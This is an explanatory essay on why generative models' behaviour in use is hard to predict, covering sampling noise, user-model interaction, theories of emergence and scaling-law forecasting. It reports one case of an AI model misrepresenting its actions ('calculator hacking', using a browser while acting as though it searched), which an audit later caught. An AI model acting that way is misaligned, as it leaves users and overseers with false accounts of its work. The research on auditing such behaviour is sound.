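# Emergent behaviour in generative AI and why the results of people and models working together are hard to predict

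## How a conversation with a generative model produces its output

A generative model is a computer system that produces text, images or actions by sampling, or drawing at random from probabilities learned from data. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Almost a billion people were using such systems by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. How a model behaves in use depends on the model, on what people ask of it, and on how the person and the model respond to each other. Unplanned behaviour can come from any of these, but developers can study only the model at length before release.

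An evaluation is any test of a model, and a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers score models. Deployment is the period in which real people use a released model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. How a model writes a reply helps explain this gap.

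### Training, post-training and sampling

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage of existing text. An algorithm compares that prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it) to make that token more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model continues text well. Developers don't write its rules by hand, so they have no list to consult when they want to know what it will do.

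After this stage alone, a model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Post-training, the training that follows, shapes how it responds to people. Anthropic describes three methods for its Claude models: training on synthetic documents that fit the company's written account of Claude's intended character, training on examples of good replies to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. That account, *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, says the training methods "remain imperfect and imprecise". This imprecision matters more than it used to because recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

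When people use the model, its weights stay fixed. The model takes in its context: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. It computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, halving the temperature moves them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and doubling it moves them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token. Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Providers leave randomness in on purpose because varied outputs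 tend to be more fluent and creative and, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), can also be correct more often on reasoning tasks.

### Why the same prompt gives different replies

At any temperature above zero, random sampling is enough to explain why the same prompt can produce two different replies. A different token near the start changes the context for every token after it, so the replies diverge.

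Replies also differ at temperature zero, where chance should play no part. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including the word "in" after Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

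The cause is that computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When He substituted routines that keep the order constant, all 1,000 texts came out identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

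This kind of noise hardly affects a token whose probability is close to 0 or 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant effects at probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token is less certain. The noise can still matter in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, since a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain and, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports, to a different test score. Engineers can remove the noise if they accept a slower service, but this does not remove the variation that comes from the user.

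### A conversation as two alternating draws

Write uₜ for the user's message at turn t, mₜ for the model's reply, and hₜ for the history, meaning everything that both sides wrote before that turn. Then each turn consists of two draws:

uₜ ~ H(· | hₜ)

mₜ ~ M(· | hₜ, uₜ)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and the bar means "given". H is the distribution of what people write next, and M is the distribution of what the model writes next. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes conversation in almost exactly these terms. H only describes what an observer can expect across many users without seeing into their minds. It does not assume that people choose their words at random.

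The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the terms:

P(conversation) = H(u₁) × M(m₁ | u₁) × H(u₂ | u₁, m₁) × M(m₂ | u₁, m₁, u₂) × …

An older version in *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2019) also gives each speaker some information that the other cannot see. This matters because users routinely know things that they do not type.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask a model whether they can still drink milk that is two days past its date, but don't mention in their first message that it also stood on the kitchen counter overnight. Seven times in ten, the model replies that such milk is usually fine if it has stayed cold and smells normal. The other three times, it asks how the person stored the milk. 20% of people mention the counter after the first reply, and 90% do after the question. The chance that the counter comes up is therefore 0.7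 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 41%. If the model always advises throwing the milk away once someone mentions the counter, the same share of people get the right advice.

A tester who knows what matters in the case then checks the same model with a single message that mentions the date and the night on the counter. The model gets it right 100% of the time. Both figures are accurate and describe the same M, but they differ because the tester has replaced H with a message of the tester's own choosing. Every test of a model alone does this in some form.

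*TurnFlow* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models play the part of users. On 200 matched test cases, it compared simulated users that reacted to the model being tested with fixed templates that supplied the prescribed information at each turn. The templates appeared to make the test easier.

### Four reasons a forecast can fail

**M is unknown on inputs nobody has tried.** A developer can run the model on any message, but not on all of them. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that some behaviours may stay unknown until a particular input produces them. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. With the right inputs, players could get it to discuss any topic, so what looked like a single-purpose product gave them access to all of GPT-3's abilities. Scaling laws,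 the formulas that relate a model's average prediction error to its size, data and computation, can't predict such behaviours, because an average over a huge body of text doesn't determine how the model responds to one unusual message.

**H is unknown.** Nobody can run H on a computer. Developers have only a record of what earlier users wrote to earlier models, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the mix of conversations changes with new applications, world events and the seasons. Working at OpenAI, they tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour across several versions of GPT-5. In the median category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation will have come from OpenAI changing the models' standing instructions in those months,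 so it doesn't measure changes in users alone. Old records can also work quite well when the new model resembles the old one. If everything else in their simulation had matched real use, using GPT-5.2 conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's rates would have put no category off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

**Each side changes what the other does next.** Suppose the developer of the milk-advice model retrains it to ask about storage 60% of the time instead of 30%. The counter now comes up in 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 62% of conversations. The same users with the same habits now send different messages, and a forecast based on last year's messages would miss this change.

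*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which the person influences the model. An experimenter assigns a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the same rude chatbot, with the same opening line. The therapist calms the exchange down, and the chatbot becomes calmer too. The troll answers with an insult, and the conversation escalates. An outside reader would hardly guess that the software is identical in both cases.

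Gao and colleagues observed that models are often trained on conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, so the conversations they have in use differ from those in their training. When the researchers instead trained an 8-billion-weight model on conversations it was taking part in, it outperformed a related 70-billion-weight model on long dialogues. The "user" in that experiment was also a language model, so the size of the effect with real people is still unknown.

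**Use involves far more conversations than testing.** Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one failure. If a billion people have one conversation each, the expected number of failures is 100.

Further standard testing reduces the problems of untried inputs and rare failures, though it may never eliminate either. It does little about H, or about how the person and the model adjust to each other, unless the tests include people or good stand-ins for them.

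### What one might try to predict

How bad all this is depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

Predicting the exact text of a conversation is practically impossible. Suppose a model writes a reply of 100 tokens and gives each one a probability of 0.9, which is fairly high. The chance of that exact reply is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. Routines like He's can make a reply repeatable, but only when the context is already known, and finding out what the reply is still requires running the model. By the second turn, the context also includes whatever the person chose to write.

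The rate of a known behaviour is much easier to predict than the course of a single conversation, because chance differences between conversations average out over many of them. Williams and colleagues took real past conversations up to a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often each kind of misbehaviour appeared. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted rates mostly fell within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release, and the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand replies from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand. The method was less successful at predicting how rates would change between models. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories, and its worst estimate was too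 low by a factor of 21.

A kind of behaviour that nobody has described yet is harder to forecast, because a forecaster cannot count instances of it. Researchers can still search for it. The 21-fold miss involved what OpenAI's researchers call "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. This first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran an automated audit over simulated conversations for that model, the audit detected the behaviour, so the same check could have caught it before release. However, this is only one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, and such a search can succeed only if the behaviour appears in the sample and the auditor recognises it as wrong.

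The formula ends at the last message, so it does not include the outcome for the person. Someone can receive sound advice about the milk and drink it anyway. Fresh and Shin show why even a full transcript is not enough to determine a conversation's effect. The traits that steer a conversation, such as the troll's hostility, may also affect how the person thinks or acts afterwards. Comparing people who had good conversations with people who had bad ones therefore mixes the effect of the conversation with the effect of those traits. Randomly assigning people to one system or another avoids this problem and gives the average difference in outcome between access to each system, E[Y(z) − Y(z′)], where Y is the outcome and z and z′ are the two systems. Testing the model alone does not measure outcomes for people. A trial with real people can estimate the average outcome for a group, but mostly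 cannot determine the outcome for one particular user.

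## What emergence means for a large generative model

Researchers often call the unplanned behaviour of generative models emergent. The word has several senses, with conflicting implications for prediction. In one sense, people can discover an emergent property only by running the system. In another, an emergent property lets people predict a system without following all of its details.

In the broadest sense, emergence means novelty. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, calls a property emergent if a whole system has it and the individual parts do not. For example, a piece of gold is shiny although a single gold atom is not. No single weight can write a sentence, so almost everything a language model does is emergent in this sense, and the label is of little use for forecasting. McKenzie treats unpredictability as a separate matter and distinguishes three kinds of prediction. Logical prediction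 means calculating a property of the whole solely from the parts and their interactions. Historical prediction means forecasting a property before anyone has observed it. Dynamical prediction means working out a system's future course, which is hard in chaotic systems because tiny differences at the start grow.

### Knowing the parts without knowing the whole

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists can start from those laws and reconstruct the world. One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass between the hydrogens and turn the pyramid inside out, which happens about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but twice the weight, and inverts at a tenth of that rate. A sugar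 molecule of about 40 atoms can't be expected to invert at all. The same laws apply to all three molecules, but a chemist needs the idea of a fixed left- or right-handed shape to describe the sugar, and that idea would be misleading for ammonia.

Even when people know the laws that govern a system's parts, explaining how the whole behaves may take a long time. According to Anderson, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, 30 years before they explained it. Developers of language models are in a similar position, because they know exactly what arithmetic each part of the network performs. The physicists did eventually succeed, with experiments to guide them, so the example shows that explaining the whole from its parts is hard, but not that it is impossible.

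Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gave a stricter definition for systems made of many small parts, with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system, applying the rule step by step. Philosophers also discuss strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that don't come from its parts. Bedau found this "uncomfortably like magic", and nothing known about language models requires it. A model's reply follows from its weights, its context, the random draws and the rounding in the computer.

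The standard illustration of emergence is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same simple rule. In the Game of Life, each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

Some patterns can be predicted without simulation. In a horizontal row of three live cells, the two end cells die and the cells above and below the middle come alive, which leaves a vertical row. The next step reverses this, so anyone can say what the pattern will look like after a million steps. But the R pentomino, a connected group of five cells, grows irregularly and throws off small moving patterns called gliders. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow forever except to run it. It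 settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. A faster computer would reach the answer sooner but would still have to compute the steps.

Nobody had found a shortcut for the R pentomino, though Bedau had no proof that none existed. But people can arrange patterns in the game that work as a universal computer, which proves that no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

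*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection that the definition describes the limits of our knowledge rather than the system itself. Bedau held that a shorter derivation either exists or doesn't, whether or not anyone knows of it. The dispute matters less to a forecaster, who can't use a shorter derivation that nobody has discovered.

### Emergence as a shorter description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, start from what scientists gain when a system has emergent properties. To follow a fluid molecule by molecule, a physicist would need the position and momentum of every one. Fluid dynamics replaces all of these with a few bulk quantities, such as total mass and pressure, and still predicts how the fluid will flow. Replacing many details with a few large-scale variables in this way is known as coarse-graining. Krakauer and colleagues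 hold that a claim of emergence requires, at a minimum, a coarse-grained description that is shorter than the original and still predicts. They list five conditions, at least some of which should be met:

1. Scaling: as the number of parts grows, a new internal organisation appears that has a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation has a new description.
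3. Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a set of basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, in which it can encode regularities.
5. Generalisation: abilities that arise from one task help with different ones.

A test score can't establish most of these, because they concern what happens inside the system. One possible example of compression comes from a model that researchers trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Inside it they found a representation of the board, which nobody had described to it. Krakauer and colleagues consider the case unproven. They see only weak evidence that the model used the representation to predict moves, and another study found that the representation amounted to a large collection of rules of thumb, which is hardly a compressed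 description.

Krakauer and colleagues are also cautious because language models learn from human text. In physics and chemistry, complex structure comes from simple parts following simple rules, as when atoms form a crystal. The researchers call this "knowledge-out" emergence. They use "knowledge-in" for organisms, brains, economies and language models, which take in structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts every weight in a language model to fit a huge body of writing that already contains facts, procedures and arguments. If training builds a procedure for arithmetic into the weights, we would ordinarily say that the model learned it. The procedure might work only once its last piece is in place, which would make the model's score jump. Krakauer and colleagues would not count that jump as emergence.

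This is why they criticize machine-learning papers, which mostly use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger, or that nobody trained for. Researchers also dispute whether the jumps are real or an effect of the scoring method. Even if the jumps are real, surprise depends on what the observer expected, and an expert on one system may foresee what surprises everyone else. Philosophers sometimes define emergence by surprise too, though. *Varieties of Emergence* calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent when it is "unexpected" given the principles that govern the lower level.

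The machine-learning usage does not distinguish between behaviour that nobody foresaw and behaviour that arises from new internal organisation, but the stricter standard does. A model may do something unforeseen without any new organisation to explain it, or it may have such organisation and behave exactly as everyone expected.

### Can emergence both limit prediction and make it cheaper?

Bedau uses emergence to mean that a forecaster has to run the system to predict its behaviour, whereas Krakauer and colleagues use it to mean that the forecaster can ignore most of the details once somebody has found the right large-scale variables. Both can be true of the same system if the forecaster asks different questions about it.

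In Bedau's own example, the Game of Life, the only way to find out whether a glider will soon appear from most starting grids is to run the game. But anyone who runs many random grids can count how often gliders appear and reliably estimate the probability that one will appear in the next random grid. The forecasts of misbehaviour rates from past conversations work in much the same way.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found examples in which the large-scale description is exact. They studied automata made of a single row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if all three cells are 1, or if one neighbour is the only 1 among them. The resulting pattern looks random.

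We can divide the row into blocks of three and give a block the value 1 only if all three of its cells are 1. A block will have the value 1 in three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks have the value 1 now. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, one of the simplest of the 256. They do so because an unbroken run of three or more 1s loses one cell at each end at every step, and no new run of that length can form. A run of 101 cells will therefore be 21 cells long after 40 steps, whatever happens in the rest of the row.

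Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, which can perform any computation and which nobody can predict in detail without running it. But one coarse version of rule 110 records only that a certain five-cell pattern never reappears after the start, and some coarse rules are as complicated as the originals. A coarse description is useful only if it keeps what the forecaster wants to know, and even in the good example, rule 128 leaves out the scattered single 1s.

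### Language models as weakly emergent systems

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that language models resemble cellular automata. Each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total, but the only way to find out what a network will be able to do is to train it. Havlík also cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion could affect the result of training as much as starting again with random weights.

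Havlík objects to defining emergent abilities as those that large models have and small ones lack. If people had only ever built large models, the abilities would be the same, but nobody could call them emergent under this definition because there would be no small models for comparison. This is a good argument against the definition. Havlík's own account of emergence is weaker, because it rests on an analogy, and Havlík offers it as a hypothesis. Two networks can end up with different weights and similar abilities, so sensitivity in the weights doesn't prove that the abilities are unpredictable.

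The case for emergence also depends on the process, because Bedau's definition applies to a specific system, state and rule. During training, the rule changes the weights. When the model writes a reply, the weights stay fixed and the rule adds tokens. In a conversation, the rule must also include whatever makes the person write the next message. Havlík's argument is mainly about training. Writing a reply may also be weakly emergent, but this is only a modest obstacle for a developer, who can run the finished model to see what it writes. The developer cannot do the same with the person in a conversation.

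In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) focus more on how to study models than on whether they meet a definition. They imagine a "Newformer", a new kind of model that outperforms all others, works on unfamiliar principles and costs too much for anyone to train again. Smaller versions behave differently. Researchers would have to study it as astronomers study stars, by observing what it does and looking for regularities.

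Copying is their main example. To help older systems summarise articles, engineers added a mechanism that copied names and phrases from the original. The designers of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, added no such mechanism. They let each position in a text draw on every earlier position, largely to make computation more efficient, and copying appeared as a side effect of training. Researchers first described this large-scale behaviour, then used the description to guide their search for the parts of the network that did the copying. They found "induction heads", components that continue more abstract patterns and appear to be responsible for a model's ability to learn from examples in its context.

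Benchmarks are poor at finding such behaviours because someone has to think of a behaviour before writing a test for it. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* points out that no existing test could have revealed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would summarise an article if the user typed "TL;DR" after it. People discovered this by looking at what the model wrote.

Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a rule that takes an input and predicts some feature of the output, such as whether a picture will contain a dog. They measure how much a rule explains by how far it reduces uncertainty about what the model will produce:

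information from the rule = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains once the rule's prediction is known

How much a rule helps to predict a model's behaviour depends on what people ask the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we only want to predict whether a model refuses a request. A rule sorts requests into two kinds, and the model refuses 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. If users send equal numbers of each, the model refuses half of all requests, and the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing the kind of request reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the rule provides 0.53 bits of information. If the users change and only 2% of requests are of the first kind, the same rule provides only 0.05 bits about the same model, because most refusals are then of requests that the rule classes as safe.

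### Properties that belong to the person and the model together

In the earlier milk example, the same model did much better with a tester than with ordinary users, because many users left out a fact that mattered. The rate of good advice is therefore a property of the model and its users together.

Safety engineers have long made a similar point about machinery. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of whole systems. Nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve. Even a perfectly reliable valve can be part of an unsafe plant, because safety depends on what the valve is connected to and how the operators use it.

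One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, and the software took this for a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software had each worked as their designers intended. Like a reliability figure for the valve, a benchmark score for a language model describes only one part of a system. The results of a person and a model working together are even harder to predict, because engineers can specify how a leg sensor and a program should interact, but nobody can specify what a user will do.

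In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) similarly argued that scientists should study algorithms in general in their social environments, as biologists study animals in the environments they live in. Even complete access to a system's source code may not be enough to predict its output. Prediction is harder still when the algorithm changes its own surroundings, as a chatbot does when its reply affects the user's next message. Rahwan and colleagues expected the questions to be most complex in "hybrid systems", in which many people and machines interact and produce collective behaviour. Their article, written before chatbots were in wide use, proposes a new field. It gives reasons to study people and machines together but doesn't measure how much the combination matters.

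*Human-machine social systems* (2024) likewise holds that collective outcomes can't necessarily be deduced from individual preferences and behaviour alone. McKenzie describes a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling that shows how this can happen even among people. Red and blue residents live on a grid, and each moves if too few neighbours share their colour. Sharply segregated districts form even if residents want only 30% of their neighbours to be similar. Someone who knew every resident's preference might still not guess this outcome, but it was easy to obtain by running the process, which Schelling did by moving pieces on a checkerboard.

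A conversation usually has only two participants, which rules out some senses of emergence. Anderson's argument is about large numbers of particles, and the scaling condition of Krakauer and colleagues is about adding parts. In a conversation, the number of turns grows instead. McKenzie notes that chaotic systems are similar, because they may have few parts but develop complex behaviour over many repetitions. Bedau's definition can cover a conversation if one treats the person and the model as the parts and their exchange as the process to be run.

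### Which sense the claim of unpredictability needs

The claim that tests of a model alone can't predict how people will fare with it requires only two conditions. The outcome must depend on both the model and the person, much as safety depends on the whole system in Leveson's account. And nobody must know a shortcut for predicting their joint result from separate measurements of each. The claim doesn't require strong emergence or abilities that appear suddenly. It also doesn't require Bedau's condition that no shortcut exists, because a shortcut nobody has found can't help a developer today.

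The interaction can be easy to calculate, as it was in the milk example, but a real developer would not know the users' half of the probabilities. Bedau made a related point that open systems, which outside events can affect, are predictable only "in principle", because the forecaster would have to know all those events in advance. Conversations with a chatbot are similar, because anything in the user's life may affect the next message.

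This is a practical claim, and it could stop being true. Researchers might find a few large-scale variables that predict how well people will do with a model, the kind of discovery Krakauer and colleagues associate with emergence. The milk example has one such variable, the share of conversations in which the user mentions the counter. It equals the share of users who get the right advice, so a forecaster who knew it could ignore everything else about the users. But this share changed when the developer retrained the model, so the forecaster would have to measure it again for each new version.

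## What training lets developers forecast about a model, and what it does not

A large training run is expensive, so developers try to forecast what it will produce by training small models first and extrapolating from the results. This works well for the average quality of a model's predictions and less well for particular abilities. Developers have no equally reliable method for forecasting dispositions, meaning how a model tends to behave when it could act in several ways.

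### Predictable averages

The quantity that developers forecast best is the loss, a measure of prediction error. Each token in a text contributes −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that token before seeing it, and the loss is the average over all tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one with a probability of 0.05 contributes 3.0, so a lower loss means better predictions. In its simplest form, a scaling law is a power law:

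L(N) = a × N^(−b)

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of small models. The formula is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a developer can extend the line to predict the loss of a larger model before training it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts b at about 0.076, so a tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by about 16%. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and computation, but a developer has to increase all three together, because a shortage of one limits the gains from the others. The line must eventually flatten, because no model can predict text perfectly.

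In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that large models combine this predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities, inputs and outputs. They thought the predictability encouraged companies to invest, because they could calculate how much it would cost to reach a given loss, but that the unpredictability made it hard to foresee what would happen once people used the model.

One of their experiments shows how a smooth trend can help a developer. They gave language models a person's age, gender, occupation and past film ratings, and asked how many stars out of five the person would give another film. The smallest model had a typical error of 1.06 stars and the largest 0.94. Predicting each film's average rating gave an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system achieved 0.82. When the researchers extended the trend, they found that a language model used in this way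 would need 800 trillion weights to match the specialised system, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, one of the largest models of the time. The forecast was useful because it gave developers a reason not to build the product.

They could make that forecast because they had already chosen the task and measured performance on it at several model sizes. The loss alone would not have been enough. Suppose one token in a million in the test text is a digit in the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right digit from 0.1 to almost 1. The larger model has learned to add, but its average loss is only about 0.000002 lower. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

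A smooth trend can also be unwelcome. When the researchers sampled 25 continuations of each of 1,000 texts, 500 of which were toxic, larger models produced steadily more toxic output. The researchers measured toxicity with an automatic detector, and such detectors have known biases, but another research group had seen a very similar trend. Larger models were better at predicting text in general, and some of the text people write is toxic.

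In another experiment, Ganguli and colleagues chose a task they thought no language model should do. They gave models short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, though nobody had trained the models for this task. Their largest model, with 52 billion weights, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. It was also biased in a similar way. When the description included race, the rate at which the model wrongly predicted reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

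### Abilities that appear at a certain size

Arithmetic is the best-known example of an ability that the loss did not reveal. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. A forecaster who had tested only the small versions would have seen almost no improvement with size and would probably have predicted the same for larger ones.

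Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such abilities and called them emergent, in the machine-learning sense. Typically, models over a wide range of sizes score close to random guessing, and larger models score well above it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from history to law, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing. Models trained with 30 to 50 times as much computation did much better.

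GPT-3's developers misjudged why it failed a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when its prompt included one worked example. The developers suggested that the design might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, a larger model with 540 billion weights, without that design change. PaLM scored above chance, which showed that more scale was enough.

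The size at which an ability appears can change with a model's design and training, so a threshold found in one family of models can mislead a developer who uses different data or methods. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion weights before their arithmetic improved sharply, about five times as many as GPT-3 needed. But when researchers trained LaMDA models to write out their intermediate steps, even one with 40 million weights did better on eight-digit sums. Similarly, in one study, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion weights or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones, but another team soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design.

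### How much of the jump comes from the scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer is five tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that errors are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵:

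| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 77% |

Even if accuracy on each token improves steadily as models get larger, the score for whole answers will stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply. A model with a 0.2 chance of getting each token right gets only about one in 3,000 five-token answers right, so it would probably score zero on a test of a few hundred sums.

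Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the improvement looked gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, the smaller models did get some sums right. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two kinds of score. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. Finally, they produced artificial jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

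A sudden jump in a benchmark score therefore isn't good evidence of a sudden change inside the model, and anyone who claims such a change needs to show it with a score that could have revealed gradual progress. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability of the right answer was improving even in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They also pointed out that exact matching can't be the whole explanation, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer right.

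However, people often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with four correct digits out of five is wrong, and a program with one serious error may not run, so the jump in scores matters to users even if the model improved steadily. Strict scoring was therefore a reasonable way to measure whether GPT-3 could add, although it was a poor way to study what changed inside the model.

The strict score is hard to forecast even when progress is gradual, because a small error in estimating p compounds over the steps of a task. Suppose a forecaster expects a model to get each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, but it manages only 98%. The forecaster will predict that 37% of attempts succeed, when only 13% do. Real models may also correct their mistakes, in which case errors are not independent and the forecaster has to estimate how often those corrections happen.

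On a multiple-choice test, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.34 gets the question right if every other option is at 0.33 or below, but wrong if one of them is at 0.35. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of particular wrong options too, and these needn't follow the trend of the right one. Schaeffer and others identified this in 2024 as a reason such scores had been hard to predict.

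### Forecasting task scores in 2025 and 2026

Many forecasters now use a scaling law to predict a model's loss from the planned amount of computation, then use results from existing models to predict a task score from that loss. According to the review of earlier work in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple power law when researchers hold everything except computation constant. This often fails in realistic conditions because developers train their models in different ways, scores are noisy and some abilities appear abruptly. If developers train their models on the test or on similar tasks during post-training, the scores can look more predictable, but the forecast may then depend on how much of this training each model received.

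Two models with the same average loss can also differ in what they predict well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to forecast a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's forecasts of accuracy were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for standard S-shaped curves. It also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. The researchers chose a neural network because some scores rose steadily as models grew, others levelled off, and a few got worse.

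An average error of 2% is small enough to be useful for planning, though the error on a single task could be much larger. The method also requires an existing test and earlier scores on it.

Chance during training also makes a model's abilities harder to forecast. Each run begins with random weights and takes its data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Ganguli and colleagues mention research on Atari games in which changing only the seed gave very different results. To study how this affects apparent jumps in ability, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of small language models on artificial tasks, changing only the seed. On some tasks the copies fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful copies changed gradually,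 but a researcher who looked at only one copy of each size could see either a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough.

If three sizes of model, from smallest to largest, learn a task with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, a laboratory that trains each size once has a 32% chance of seeing two failures followed by a success, and the same chance of seeing one failure followed by two successes. The laboratory would report a threshold at the largest size in the first case and at the middle size in the second, even though the probability of success rose in equal steps. Averaging over many training runs would solve this problem for small models, but few developers could afford to do that with their largest one. Even a perfect forecast of the probabilities would therefore leave them unsure which result they would get.

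We don't know how often this happens in large models trained on ordinary text. The many related tasks in that text might make learning more reliable, and scaling laws suggest that at least the average loss varies little from run to run.

### Abilities found after release

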